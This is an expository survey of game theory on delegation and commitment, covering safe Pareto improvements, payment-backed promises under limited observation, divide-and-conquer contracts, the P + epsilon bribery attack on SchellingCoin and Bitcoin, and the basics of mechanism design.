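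Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked when contracts that rivals cannot see still work as commitments. Such contracts do not change the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. But Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. Provisions that exist only to motivate the agent or share risk can then also commit the agent in dealings with others. For example, a firm that cannot see how hard its sales staff work may need to pay commission, and rivals can infer, without reading the contracts, that the staff will sell aggressively.

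Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption that managers know each other's incentives by arguing that contracts change infrequently, so managers who compete repeatedly would learn them. They also point out that each owner wants its manager's incentives to be known. These arguments are a better answer to the objection that an owner may be unable to publicise a contract than to the objection that an owner can secretly change it.

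Secret contracts can be more useful when players move in sequence. Kockesen uses a game in which a firm gets 0 if it stays out of a market, −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights, and 2 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates it. Suppose the incumbent gets 5 if the firm stays out, 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting. Accommodating weakly dominates fighting, because it gives the incumbent more if the firm enters and the same if it doesn't. If the incumbent has promised to pay a third party slightly more than 2 whenever it accommodates, fighting becomes the better response to entry. A firm that expects this promise stays out, so the incumbent pays nothing and has no reason to cancel the promise secretly. But because the contract is secret, the firm could instead expect no such promise, and then it would enter. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential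 games in which both players can sign secret contracts.

Renegotiation can still undo the commitment. Once a firm has entered, fighting gives the incumbent and the third party a total of 0, while accommodating gives them 2, so both can gain by changing the contract. *Commitments with Third Parties* shows that if the principal, the agent and the opponent can all bargain freely after the contract is signed, the principal can never do better by employing an agent than by acting alone. To gain from the contract, the principal must be able to cut off communication with the agent or keep the agent from talking to the opponent.

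### Instructions that cannot leave anyone worse off

Firm 1's owner gained at Firm 2's expense and had to predict how Firm 2 would respond. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, asked whether principals can instruct their delegates in a way that leaves no principal worse off, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes no one worse off, and it is *safe* if this holds with certainty rather than only on average.

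Their main example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert with oil under it. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it:

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
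| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries leave the decision to expert representatives, Alice and Bob. Both strategies with an army strictly dominate both strategies without one, so the representatives will raise armies. Two of the four remaining profiles are pure equilibria. In each, one country demands the desert and the other yields. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to yield, there will be a war.

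The countries can agree to give their representatives new instructions. Alice and Bob must not raise armies, and they must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. A contract could do this by paying them according to the assigned payoffs in this table:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Assigned payoffs without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
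| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob still have the same reasons to demand the desert or yield it, so they will make the same choices without armies as with them. But if both demand it, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

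The countries do not need to know how likely war was. If its probability was $p$, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff by $4p$, which is never negative. For example, if Alice and Bob would have played the mixed equilibrium, each would have demanded the desert with probability $1/4$, so the probability of war would have been $1/16$. The instructions then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

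The countries also do not need to agree about what would have happened without the new instructions. Suppose each expects its own representative to win the desert peacefully, which is worth 2. Neither would then accept a coin toss for the desert, which is worth 1 on average. Both can accept the new instructions, because a country that would have got 2 still gets 2.

The instructions have to be conditional on each other, because if Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could send its army and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest contracts that refer to one another, or a joint contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed. They also mention software agents whose goals come from publicly verifiable programs. If the instructions can refer to each other, giving them is a Nash equilibrium, provided the default gives each principal at least the lowest payoff the others could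 force on it.

### The two assumptions

The argument requires two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never play a strictly dominated strategy and that removing one does not change what they choose. Applying this assumption repeatedly allows iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

The second is that delegates play games of the same structure alike, once no strictly dominated strategies remain. Two games have the same structure if the strategies can be matched so that each player's payoffs in one game are

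$$m_i U_i + b_i, \quad \text{with } m_i > 0,$$

where $U_i$ is that player's payoff at the matching profile in the other. The countries could therefore add 3 to all the assigned payoffs, so that neither representative ever faced a negative payment, without changing the argument.

The strategies of two games can sometimes be matched in several ways. Rock–paper–scissors, for example, matches itself with every strategy unchanged, but also with rock renamed paper, paper renamed scissors and scissors renamed rock. Play cannot follow both matchings, because a player who chooses rock does not also choose paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play follows one of the possible matchings. This is enough, because if one matching makes no player worse off, the same is true of every other matching.

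The first assumption cannot simply be extended to weak dominance, because the order of elimination can then decide the outcome, as in the earlier game with rows A to D. If deleting weakly dominated strategies never changed what the delegates chose, the different orders would require them to choose two different profiles at once. Strict dominance avoids this contradiction, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that they could have used any other dominance concept for which order does not matter. A principal who relies on their assumption should therefore ensure that the contract gives the delegate a strict advantage, even if only a penny.

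### An improvement that needs only one principal

Sometimes one principal can bring about a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can use it honestly or steal from it, and Robot 2 can guard it or allow free access. Each robot also chooses one of two projects. Stealing strictly dominates honest use for Robot 1's owner, so Robot 2 guards the resource, which makes both robots less productive. Dominance does not settle which projects the robots choose.

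Robot 1's owner can order it to use the resource honestly. Robot 2 then does better by allowing free access. To keep the choice of projects strategically the same, the owner also assigns Robot 1 the payoffs in the last column:

| Projects | Stealing and guarding | Honest use and free access | Robot 1's assigned payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| Robot 1 chooses 1, Robot 2 chooses 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
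| Robot 1 chooses 2, Robot 2 chooses 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Both choose 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

Robot 2's payoffs are all 1 higher than before, so its part of the game has the same structure and the robot needs no new instructions. Both owners gain at least 1, whichever projects the robots would have chosen. As in the example of the two firms, the delegate uses strategies that are strictly dominated under its principal's payoffs, but here the other principal gains too.

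Robot 1's owner could do even better by ordering it to use the resource honestly and work on project 2. Robot 2 would then choose project 2 as well, guaranteeing Robot 1's owner 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a principal who alone can commit will often prefer this kind of commitment. But they argue that the other side may resist such pressure, out of fairness or to protect its reputation, whereas it has no reason to resist a change that can only help it.

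### Commitments that others can check

It is easier to promise that a delegate will follow artificial payoffs than to prove it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) write in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that proving it seems to require a clear view of how the delegate makes decisions, which is unattainable when the people deciding have their own stake in the outcome. They therefore studied commitments that others can verify afterwards by observing what the players did, so that the commitments can be enforced through courts or reputation.

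One such commitment is to give up certain strategies. Another is to play a *token game*, which doesn't require a delegate. The players write down moves that have no effect of their own, reveal them at the same time, and then play the real game as they agreed in advance for that combination of moves.

In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage. Each can claim part of it or all of it, and can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. Claiming all of it is strictly dominated, which leaves the choice between navy and announcement for the partial claim. The token game turns each payoff $v$ into $0.6v + 2$:

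| | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |

The extra payoff comes from profiles that the countries would never reach on their own. If both claim the whole passage but only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery that favours the first country with probability two thirds gives average payoffs of 5 and 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for both countries when both send navies in the token game, but the formula requires −4, which they can achieve by tossing a coin between two navies and two announcements.)

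The instructions to Alice and Bob removed war completely, but it is still possible in the token game. Delegates can act as if a harmless outcome were terrible. Players who act for themselves respond to the payoffs they will actually receive, so a clash must remain bad enough to preserve the game's structure.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way around this limit by involving an outsider. In their version of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve. Both get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve, while a lone darer gets 5 and the other player gets 1. The players agree to play a token version and then both swerve in the real game, whatever the token result. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the token result would have given in the original game. If both dared in the token game,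 each must therefore give up 12 of real value, and the total of 24 goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand.

The outsider should pay something for this right unless it is certain that the players will not both dare. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability one sixth, so the right is worth $24/36$, or two thirds. If the outsider pays that much, each player gains one third whatever happens. The outsider has to predict how the game will be played and may lose money, but the players don't have to predict anything. The scheme also requires that the outsider cannot influence play and that the players learn nothing about each other from the sale price, which can be kept hidden until the game is over.

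Payments between the players can also create safe improvements, even in some games with no strictly dominated strategies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine strategies per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than those without. Allowing mixed strategies to dominate others increased the frequency of improvements by 11% to 53%, depending on the type of commitment, because it eliminated more strategies at the start.

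### Objections to safe improvements

People may treat two games differently even when the payoff tables are the same. Schelling showed that labels and context can help players coordinate. A delegate might also yield to an army but not to an unarmed delegation, even if the assigned payoffs are identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the description of the game should include any context that matters. This protects the second assumption but makes it apply to fewer real situations, since the principals would have to reproduce the context as well as the payoffs.

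The assumption about dominated strategies fails if the delegates can make commitments of their own. As the example of the two firms shows, committing to a strictly dominated strategy can be profitable when a rival will respond. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that delegates, unlike their principals, cannot bind themselves or hire delegates. They also exclude repeated play, where a player may accept a loss now to influence what others do later.

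Principals may also disagree about which safe improvement to choose. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia could agree that a clash of unarmed demands will give Aliceland the whole desert. Aliceland would prefer this to the original scheme and Bobbesia would not, although both schemes are better than war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the others demand and still benefit. But if every player does this, they need another rule to settle the choice, and a player who expects the others to accept has a reason to make demands instead. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, allowing payments tended to make this bargaining harder, because money gives the players more ways to divide the gain.

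Requiring safety can rule out changes that would benefit everyone on average. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the delegates may reach either of two outcomes. One gives the first principal 4 and the second 0, and the other reverses these payoffs. If the outcomes are equally likely, each principal expects 2. Another feasible profile would give each of them 3, but it is not a safe improvement because the principal who would have got 4 loses 1. No feasible profile improves on either outcome for one principal without hurting the other, so this game has no safe improvement.

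Later work looks at whether each player has a reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who act through computer programs that can respond to each other. The programs compute what they would have done by default and, if the result is inefficient, replace it with one that is better for both players. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems able to check each other's source code might use such schemes to avoid disastrous bargaining failures. Being able to check source code could also make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more tempting.

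## What the promiser must observe and be trusted for

A cheap promise works only if the promiser can tell when to pay and the players trust it to do so. Monderer and Tennenholtz's model assumes both.

### Seeing what everyone did

Suppose two players each decide whether to join a project:

| | Column joins | Column stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row joins** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Row stays out** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

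It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to join, and also for both to stay out. If someone promises each player 1.1 for joining alone, a lone joiner gets 0.1 instead of −1, so joining becomes strictly dominant. Both players then join, so the promiser owes nothing.

To keep this promise, the promiser has to know what both players did, because Row's payment depends on Column's choice. Suppose instead that Row's payment can depend only on Row's own choice. A payment of 1.1 for joining still makes joining strictly dominant, but Row collects it even when Column joins too. Paying both players this way costs 2.2. If the players know that neither will use a dominated strategy, the promiser can pay Row alone, because Column then expects Row to join and gets 2 by joining and 0 by staying out.

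| A player's payment can depend on | What the players do | Cost of getting both to join |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' choices | Avoid dominated strategies | 0 |
| That player's own choice | Avoid dominated strategies | Just over 2 |
| That player's own choice | Also rely on each other to avoid them | Just over 1 |

### Divide-and-conquer contracts

Economists call the scheme in the last row divide and conquer. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) describes a version in which the promiser ranks the agents and makes accepting weakly dominant for the first. Accepting is then dominant for the second agent, given that the first accepts, and so on down the list. Chan notes that contracts conditional on other agents' actions would easily produce a unique equilibrium, but that in many real situations the promiser can only contract with each agent separately.

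The scheme treats identical agents differently. In an example from Halac's 2024 lecture *Contracting for Coordination*, each of two agents loses 1 if both act and 2 if only that agent acts. If the principal pays each of them 1 for acting, both acting is an equilibrium, but so is both doing nothing. To rule out the second equilibrium, the principal offers 2 to one agent, which covers the loss from acting alone, and 1 to the other. The early discounts in the telephone example work the same way, with the largest going to the first buyer.

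*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when the principal must treat agents alike or cannot steer them towards its preferred equilibrium. In the joining game, a ban on unequal offers raises the cost from just over 1 to just over 2, because both players staying out would still be an equilibrium if each were offered less than 1.

The problem disappears if each agent finds acting less attractive when others act. Halac shows that the principal can then pay each agent just enough to act when everyone else does. Acting is least attractive in that case, so the same payment is enough in all the others, and the principal would not save money by observing the other agents' actions.

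When agents differ, the order matters. Halac gives an example from work with Kremer and Winter in which a firm wants 10 from one investor and 20 from another, who could each earn 10% on a safe asset. The firm's chance of success is the amount invested divided by 30, and it can pay returns only if it succeeds. If the larger investor comes first, it needs a return of 15%, since the chance of success with only its 20 invested is two thirds. The smaller investor can then count on the larger one and needs only 10%, so the firm pays 3 + 1 = 4 in total. In the opposite order, the smaller investor needs 30% and the larger 10%, for a total of 5. If the firm could make each return depend on whether the other investor took part, it would offer the higher returns only to a lone investor and pay 3 when both invested.

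For networks, Chan finds that the promiser should start with people who value the network little compared with how much their presence matters to others. Suppose joining costs Ann and Bob 5 each, and Ann gains 1 and Bob gains 3 if both join. The promiser must offer the full 5 to whoever comes first. If that is Ann, Bob needs only 2, for a total of 7. If Bob comes first, Ann needs 4, for a total of 9.

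Sometimes the promiser can't even observe the agent's own action. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, studied a project whose chance of success depends on how many agents make an effort. Suppose the chance is 20% if neither of two agents works, 40% if one does and 80% if both do, and that working costs an agent 1. If an agent's colleague works, a bonus of 2.5 for success is enough, because working adds 40 points to the chance of success. If the colleague shirks, working adds only 20 points, and the agent needs a bonus of 5. Bonuses of 5 and 2.5 therefore get both to work, at an expected cost of 80% of 7.5, or 6. If the promiser could see who worked, paying each agent slightly more than 1 would be enough. Winter proved that every agent must receive a different reward exactly when the technology has increasing returns to scale, as it does here.

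Public offers are important to this result. In Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport's *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (2020), agents know only their own bonus and the probabilities of different rankings, and identical agents receive identical bonuses. In the example above, an agent who is equally likely to be first or second, and who expects anyone ranked higher to work, adds 30 points on average by working. A bonus of 3.33 is then enough, and the expected cost falls to about 5.33. (The chain of reasoning needs a starting point, so there must be a small chance that the promiser offers an agent 5, which tells that agent that they are first.)

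A divide-and-conquer scheme can also fail if its offers are secret. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that such offers cannot arise in equilibrium if agents see only their own offers and an unexpected offer does not change their beliefs about the other offers. In the joining game, the promiser would be tempted to cut Row's payment secretly, because Row would still expect Column to join and so would join without the payment. Column can foresee this, so it can no longer be sure that joining is dominant for Row.

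### Imperfect evidence

A promiser may have evidence about everyone's actions that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that in the joining game each player's action has a probability $e$ of appearing as the other action, independently of the other player's. The promiser offers Row $v$ when the evidence indicates that Row joined alone. If Column in fact stays out, Row prefers to join when

$$(1-e)^2 v - 1 > e(1-e)v, \quad \text{or} \quad v > \frac{1}{(1-e)(1-2e)}.$$

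With an error rate of 10%, the promise has to be above 1.39. It is also no longer free, because when both players join, the evidence will sometimes suggest that one of them stayed out. The expected cost for the two players together is just over

$$\frac{2e}{1-2e},$$

which is 0.25 at an error rate of 10% and 1 at 25%. As the error rate approaches one half, the evidence becomes worthless and both the promise and its cost grow without limit.

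*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses such problems for finite games in general, allowing punishments as well as rewards. With full observation the task is trivial, because the promiser can punish anyone who deviates. With probabilistic evidence, payments can produce any desired payoffs if and only if the evidence is good enough to infer essentially everything that happened. If two strategy profiles always produce the same evidence, the players must receive the same payments at both. For example, a promiser who sees only Row's action must pay Row the same amount for joining alone as for joining with Column.

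Schwartzbach also proved that the payments must grow in proportion to the intended level of security. In the joining game, the promiser must replace the 1 in the numerator of the condition for $v$ with $1 + s$ to make joining better than staying out by a margin $s$ when the other player stays out. Finding the best scheme is computationally feasible when players move in turn and see all earlier moves, but Schwartzbach conjectured that it is hard otherwise. The applications are online trade without a central intermediary and joint computations by parties who keep their inputs secret.

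### Private information

Even perfect observation of actions may not be enough if the players know something about their own payoffs that the promiser does not. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which Player 1 privately receives one of two signals and then chooses U or D. These are Player 1's payoffs if Player 2 plays L:

| Player 1's signal | U | D | Action the promiser wants |
|---|---|---|---|
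| $s_1$ | 0 | 7 | U |
| $t_1$ | 5 | 4 | D |

The target is an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning that each player's plan is a best response whatever signals the players receive, provided that the others follow their own plans. The plan for Player 2 does not prescribe L here, so any payment attached to L would be an unrealised offer. With known payoffs, the promiser could make it as large as necessary. But the promiser does not see the signal, so it has to offer the same payments in both cases. If it offers $x$ for U and $y$ for D, it needs

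$$0 + x \geq 7 + y \quad \text{and} \quad 5 + x \leq 4 + y.$$

The first inequality requires $x$ to be at least 7 more than $y$, and the second requires $x$ to be at least 1 less than $y$. No promise satisfies both, however much money is available.

Monderer and Tennenholtz found a more favourable case in auctions of several goods, where bidders may value a bundle differently from the sum of its parts. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, bidders report what each bundle is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. The payment rules make truthful reporting dominant, but with 20 goods, a bidder would have to value more than a million bundles to give a full report.

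VCG auctions also have ex post equilibria with much shorter reports. For example, the bidders can all treat the 20 goods as five fixed lots of four and report their true values for the 31 possible combinations of lots. Any other bundle is then valued the same as the most valuable combination of lots inside it. More generally, the permitted bundles must include the complement of each permitted bundle and the union of any two that do not overlap.

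An outsider who wants bidders to report in this way can't check whether the reported values are true, but can check whether each report has the right form. The outsider therefore promises a large sum to each bidder whose report has that form if at least one other bidder's report doesn't. If all values are below some limit $\bar{M}$, a sum of $2\bar{M} + 1$ is enough to ensure that no one gains by departing from the form. The outsider owes nothing when everyone complies.

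Bidders could still report false values in the correct form. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that they never gain by doing so if the auction is *frugal*, meaning it never gives bidders goods that add nothing to their reported value. A bidder who uses the correct form then receives only permitted bundles, and the recommended report lists their true values. The usual VCG argument for truthful reporting therefore still applies.

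Without frugality, a bidder may exploit how the auction breaks ties. In one counterexample with four goods, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the permitted bundles are nothing, $ab$, $cd$ and all four. One buyer receives $ab$ and gains 1 by making the recommended report, but receives $abc$ and gains 1.1 by making a false report in the same form. The price is zero in both cases. The false report assigns no extra value to $c$, so a frugal auction would not have included it.

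### Recommendations backed by payments

A promiser who sees only a player's action cannot tell what probabilities the player used to choose it. In matching pennies, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, but a promiser who sees heads cannot tell whether the player chose at random. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that a system administrator who can read users' programs could verify the whole strategy. For other cases, they let the promiser do the randomising.

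The promiser announces the probability of each strategy profile, draws one in secret and tells each player only the strategy it recommends for them. It also promises a large payment to anyone who follows their recommendation when someone else does not. If everyone follows their recommendation, the promiser pays nothing.

This costs the promiser nothing for any *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over recommended strategies in which each player, after learning their own recommendation, is willing to follow it as long as the others follow theirs. Following is then a best response by definition, so the payment is needed only to make up for any loss when others don't follow. The result also covers mixed equilibria, since every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

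Monderer and Tennenholtz set the payment at $2M + 1$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the absolute value of any payoff. That is not always enough, because the other player may disobey only some recommendations. Suppose Row gets 1 if the pennies match and −1 if they differ, so $M$ can be 1 and the payment is 3. The promiser tells Row to show heads, but Column shows tails whatever the recommendation, and so disobeys half the time. Row then gets $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ on average by obeying and 1 by showing tails. A payment of $4M + 1$ is always large enough, because disobedience by others can change the difference between Row's payoffs from obeying and disobeying by at most $4M$ times the probability of that disobedience. The larger promise still costs nothing, since no one collects the payment when everyone obeys.

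Recommendations can make a free promise fairer. In the game with a fast and a slow service provider, a promise that assigns the fast one to Agent 1 gives the agents 6 and 4. The promiser could instead toss a coin to decide which agent to recommend the fast provider to, which gives each agent 5 on average. In the mixed equilibrium, where each agent uses the fast provider with probability 0.8, each gets only 3.6. But players who follow recommendations generally have to trust the promiser to draw the recommendations with the announced probabilities, as well as to pay.

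### Whether the promiser could pay

A promise that costs nothing if it succeeds may still leave the promiser owing more than they can afford if it fails. In a 100-player version of the joining game, each player gains 2 if everyone joins and loses 1 by joining if anyone stays out. Joining becomes strictly dominant if the promiser agrees to pay 1.1 to each player who joins when someone else does not. If a single player stays out by mistake, the promiser owes the other 99 a total of 108.90. If each player has an independent 1% chance of failing to join, the expected payment is about 69.

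If the players know that the promiser has only 50, joining is no longer dominant, because 99 joiners could collect only about 0.51 each, which does not cover their loss of 1. In one equilibrium, 50 players join and share the promiser's money. The project fails, the joiners break even and the promiser loses all 50. With 108.90 available, the promiser would have paid nothing.

Doubts about the promiser's honesty have a similar effect. If the players in the two-person joining game think the promiser will pay with probability $q$, the payment promised for joining alone has to exceed $1/q$, which is 2 when $q = 1/2$. But raising the promise may not help, because a larger sum gives the promiser a stronger reason to default.

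### Collusion and rival promisers

As in the game with two service providers, a larger promise than necessary can tempt the players to collude. In the joining game, if the promise for joining alone is 10, the players have 9 to share when one joins and the other deliberately stays out, but only 4 when both join. Any promise between 1 and 5 prevents this. In general, players who can share money have no reason to depart from the target if no other profile gives them a larger total, counting the promised payments.

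Monderer and Tennenholtz did not analyse competition between promisers, but the joining game is enough to show how competition can undo two promises that would each have been free. One promiser wants both players to join and offers 1.1 for joining alone. Another wants both to stay out and offers 2.1 for staying out when the other player joins. Either promise would work by itself, at no cost. Together they produce this game:

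| | Column joins | Column stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row joins** | 2, 2 | 0.1, 2.1 |
| **Row stays out** | 2.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Each player now wants to do the opposite of the other. In both pure equilibria, one player joins and the other stays out, so both promisers have to pay and neither gets the outcome it wanted.

The first promiser can make joining dominant again by adding a little over 0.1 for each player when both join. It has to pay these amounts, while its rival now pays nothing. If the rival raises its offer to 3, the first promiser must spend just over 2 in total to match it, and the rival still owes nothing if it does. A promiser can therefore make an outcome expensive for someone else without spending money, but it risks the other side no longer matching its offers.

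Promisers who want the same thing have a different problem. *Contracting with Externalities* notes that when several firms offer one person bonuses for a good result, a firm that raises its bonus also benefits the others, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the rest.

### The P + epsilon attack

A promiser can make a promise believable by giving up control of the money. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The program can hold a deposit and pay it out by a fixed rule. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, describes how someone could use a promise backed this way to corrupt a vote. He credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

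The target is SchellingCoin, a proposed system for establishing facts by vote. Users vote 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward $P$. Voting honestly is a best response if users expect each other to do the same, but a unanimous false vote is also an equilibrium.

Suppose the statement is false. An attacker promises to pay $P + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive amount, to everyone who votes 1 if the majority votes 0. If the majority votes 1, the attacker pays nothing. The payoffs to an individual voter are:

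| | Vote 0 | Vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **No promise, majority votes 0** | $P$ | 0 |
| **No promise, majority votes 1** | 0 | $P$ |
| **With the promise, majority votes 0** | $P$ | $P + \varepsilon$ |
| **With the promise, majority votes 1** | 0 | $P$ |

With the promise, voting 1 is better whatever the majority does, so everyone votes 1 and the attacker pays nothing. The voters don't need to expect the attack to succeed, because the attacker bears the cost if it fails.

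Buterin suggests that the attacker could make the promise credible through a smart contract, its own reputation or a trusted escrow service. With 101 voters, a reward of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker might have to pay up to 50 voters 10.10 each, so a deposit of 505 would cover every possible claim. If the votes are recorded on the same blockchain, the contract can use them to determine who is owed payment.

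An earlier version of the idea cost the attacker more. A history published by the Ethereum Foundation (2016) dates the "bribing attacker" model to 2014 and gives an example in which the attacker pays 6 to change the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma. The attacker has to pay because the new outcome was not an equilibrium of the original game, whereas the unanimous false vote was.

When DanielVarga (2015) posted a link to Buterin's article on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that voting 1 could be dominant, because a dominant strategy seemed to imply a unique equilibrium. The payoff table leaves out the case where the other 100 voters are evenly split. A single vote then decides the majority, and the voter gets 10 either way. Voting 1 is therefore only weakly dominant, which leaves room for other equilibria. In one of them, 51 people vote 0 and 50 vote 1, so the honest answer wins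 and the attacker must pay the full 505.

### Replies to the attack

Buterin considers whether voters could coordinate on a split of this kind to collect both the system's rewards and the attacker's money. Such a split is especially attractive if the system divides a fixed sum among the majority, because the group then receives both that sum and the bribes. He objects that each individual does better by always voting 1, so the arrangement breaks down. The exact split of 51 to 50 is an exception, but only if all 51 honest voters are certain of the count. Anyone who thinks there might be one vote more or fewer for 0 does better by voting 1.

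Another defence is to let each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous one. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round too, which would require an unlimited deposit. Buterin finds two weaknesses in this. First, the attacker could buy one distant round by paying every voter whatever the result, which would cost about 1,020 in the example. Voters in all the earlier rounds would then have a reason to cooperate. Second, people value distant rewards less than immediate ones, so the necessary deposit is very large but not infinite.

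Paul Sztorc's simpler proposal has voters put down a large deposit. The closer the vote, the more of it the minority loses, up to the whole deposit near an even split, so the attacker has to promise each voter more than the deposit. If each of the 101 voters puts down 1,000, the attacker must be able to pay more than 50,000. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but fewer people could credibly promise that much.

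The same attack applies to Bitcoin. Its miners use computing power to extend the ledger, and when two versions compete, they earn a reward only on the version that wins. The reward was 25 bitcoins when Buterin wrote. An attacker who wants to reverse its own payments can promise anyone who mines on its version 25.01 bitcoins if that version loses. Mining on the attacker's version is then dominant. Miners put down no deposits, so the amount the attacker must promise depends on the rewards at stake, not on the value of the miners' equipment. For six blocks, it would be about 150 bitcoins.

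Miners might refuse a bribe because a successful attack would reduce the value of what they own. Budish had earlier put an upper limit on the cost of bribing them, equal to what they would expect to lose if the attack succeeded. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that the cost can be much lower, because an attacker can ensure that each miner's choice hardly affects the chance of success. Small miners also bear only a small part of the damage.

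Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite this weakness. He suggested that there may be enough altruistic miners to leave attackers unsure of success, and that voting systems like SchellingCoin might then also work in practice. This uncertainty matters to the attacker because the promise is free only if the attack succeeds. If 50 of the 101 voters accept the offer and 51 stay honest, the honest answer wins and the attacker loses the whole deposit.

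## Mechanisms built on the avoidance of dominated strategies

A promiser adds payments to an existing game, while a designer, such as a seller planning an auction, writes the whole game, including what each player can do, what happens as a result and who pays whom. The designer can charge players as well as reward them, but usually knows less than the promiser in the earlier sections. The players' preferences are private, and one set of rules has to work whatever those preferences are.

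### Social choice rules and implementation

A player's *type* is what that player alone knows about their own preferences. A *social choice rule* lists the outcomes the designer would accept for each combination of types. A rule that always lists exactly one outcome is a social choice *function*. A *mechanism* gives each player a set of messages and specifies the outcome of every combination of messages. For any given types, the mechanism is an ordinary game whose strategies are the messages.

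Sen (2021), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms*, says that a mechanism implements a rule if, for each combination of types, the outcomes that can occur are exactly the ones on the list. Which outcomes can occur depends on how the players behave:

- In dominant strategies, each type has a dominant message and sends it.
- In undominated strategies, each type may send any message that is undominated for that type.
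- In iteratively undominated strategies, each type may send any message that survives repeated elimination.

A promiser targets a set of strategy profiles in a game with known payoffs, and an ordinary implementation may leave some of those profiles unreachable. A mechanism designer instead targets a set of outcomes that depends on the players' types, and Sen's definition requires every outcome in that set to be possible. Payments are part of the outcome, so the designer has no separate cost to minimise.

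The first two kinds of implementation require no assumptions about what players believe. Dominant strategies are the safer basis, but designers can often implement little with them. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three alternatives can win, a designer can implement only dictatorial social choice functions in dominant strategies.

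### The second-price auction

Money makes dominant strategies much more useful. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. These are the payoffs of a bidder to whom the object is worth 10:

| | Highest rival bid is 5 | Highest rival bid is 8 | Highest rival bid is 12 | Highest rival bid is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bid 7** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
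| **Bid 10** | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bid 13** | 5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but the highest rival bid sets the price. For a bidder who values the item at 10, bidding 7 instead of 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 10, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 13 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 13, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding 10 is therefore dominant. Bonanno's *Game Theory* gives the general proof, which goes back to William Vickrey's 1961 work.

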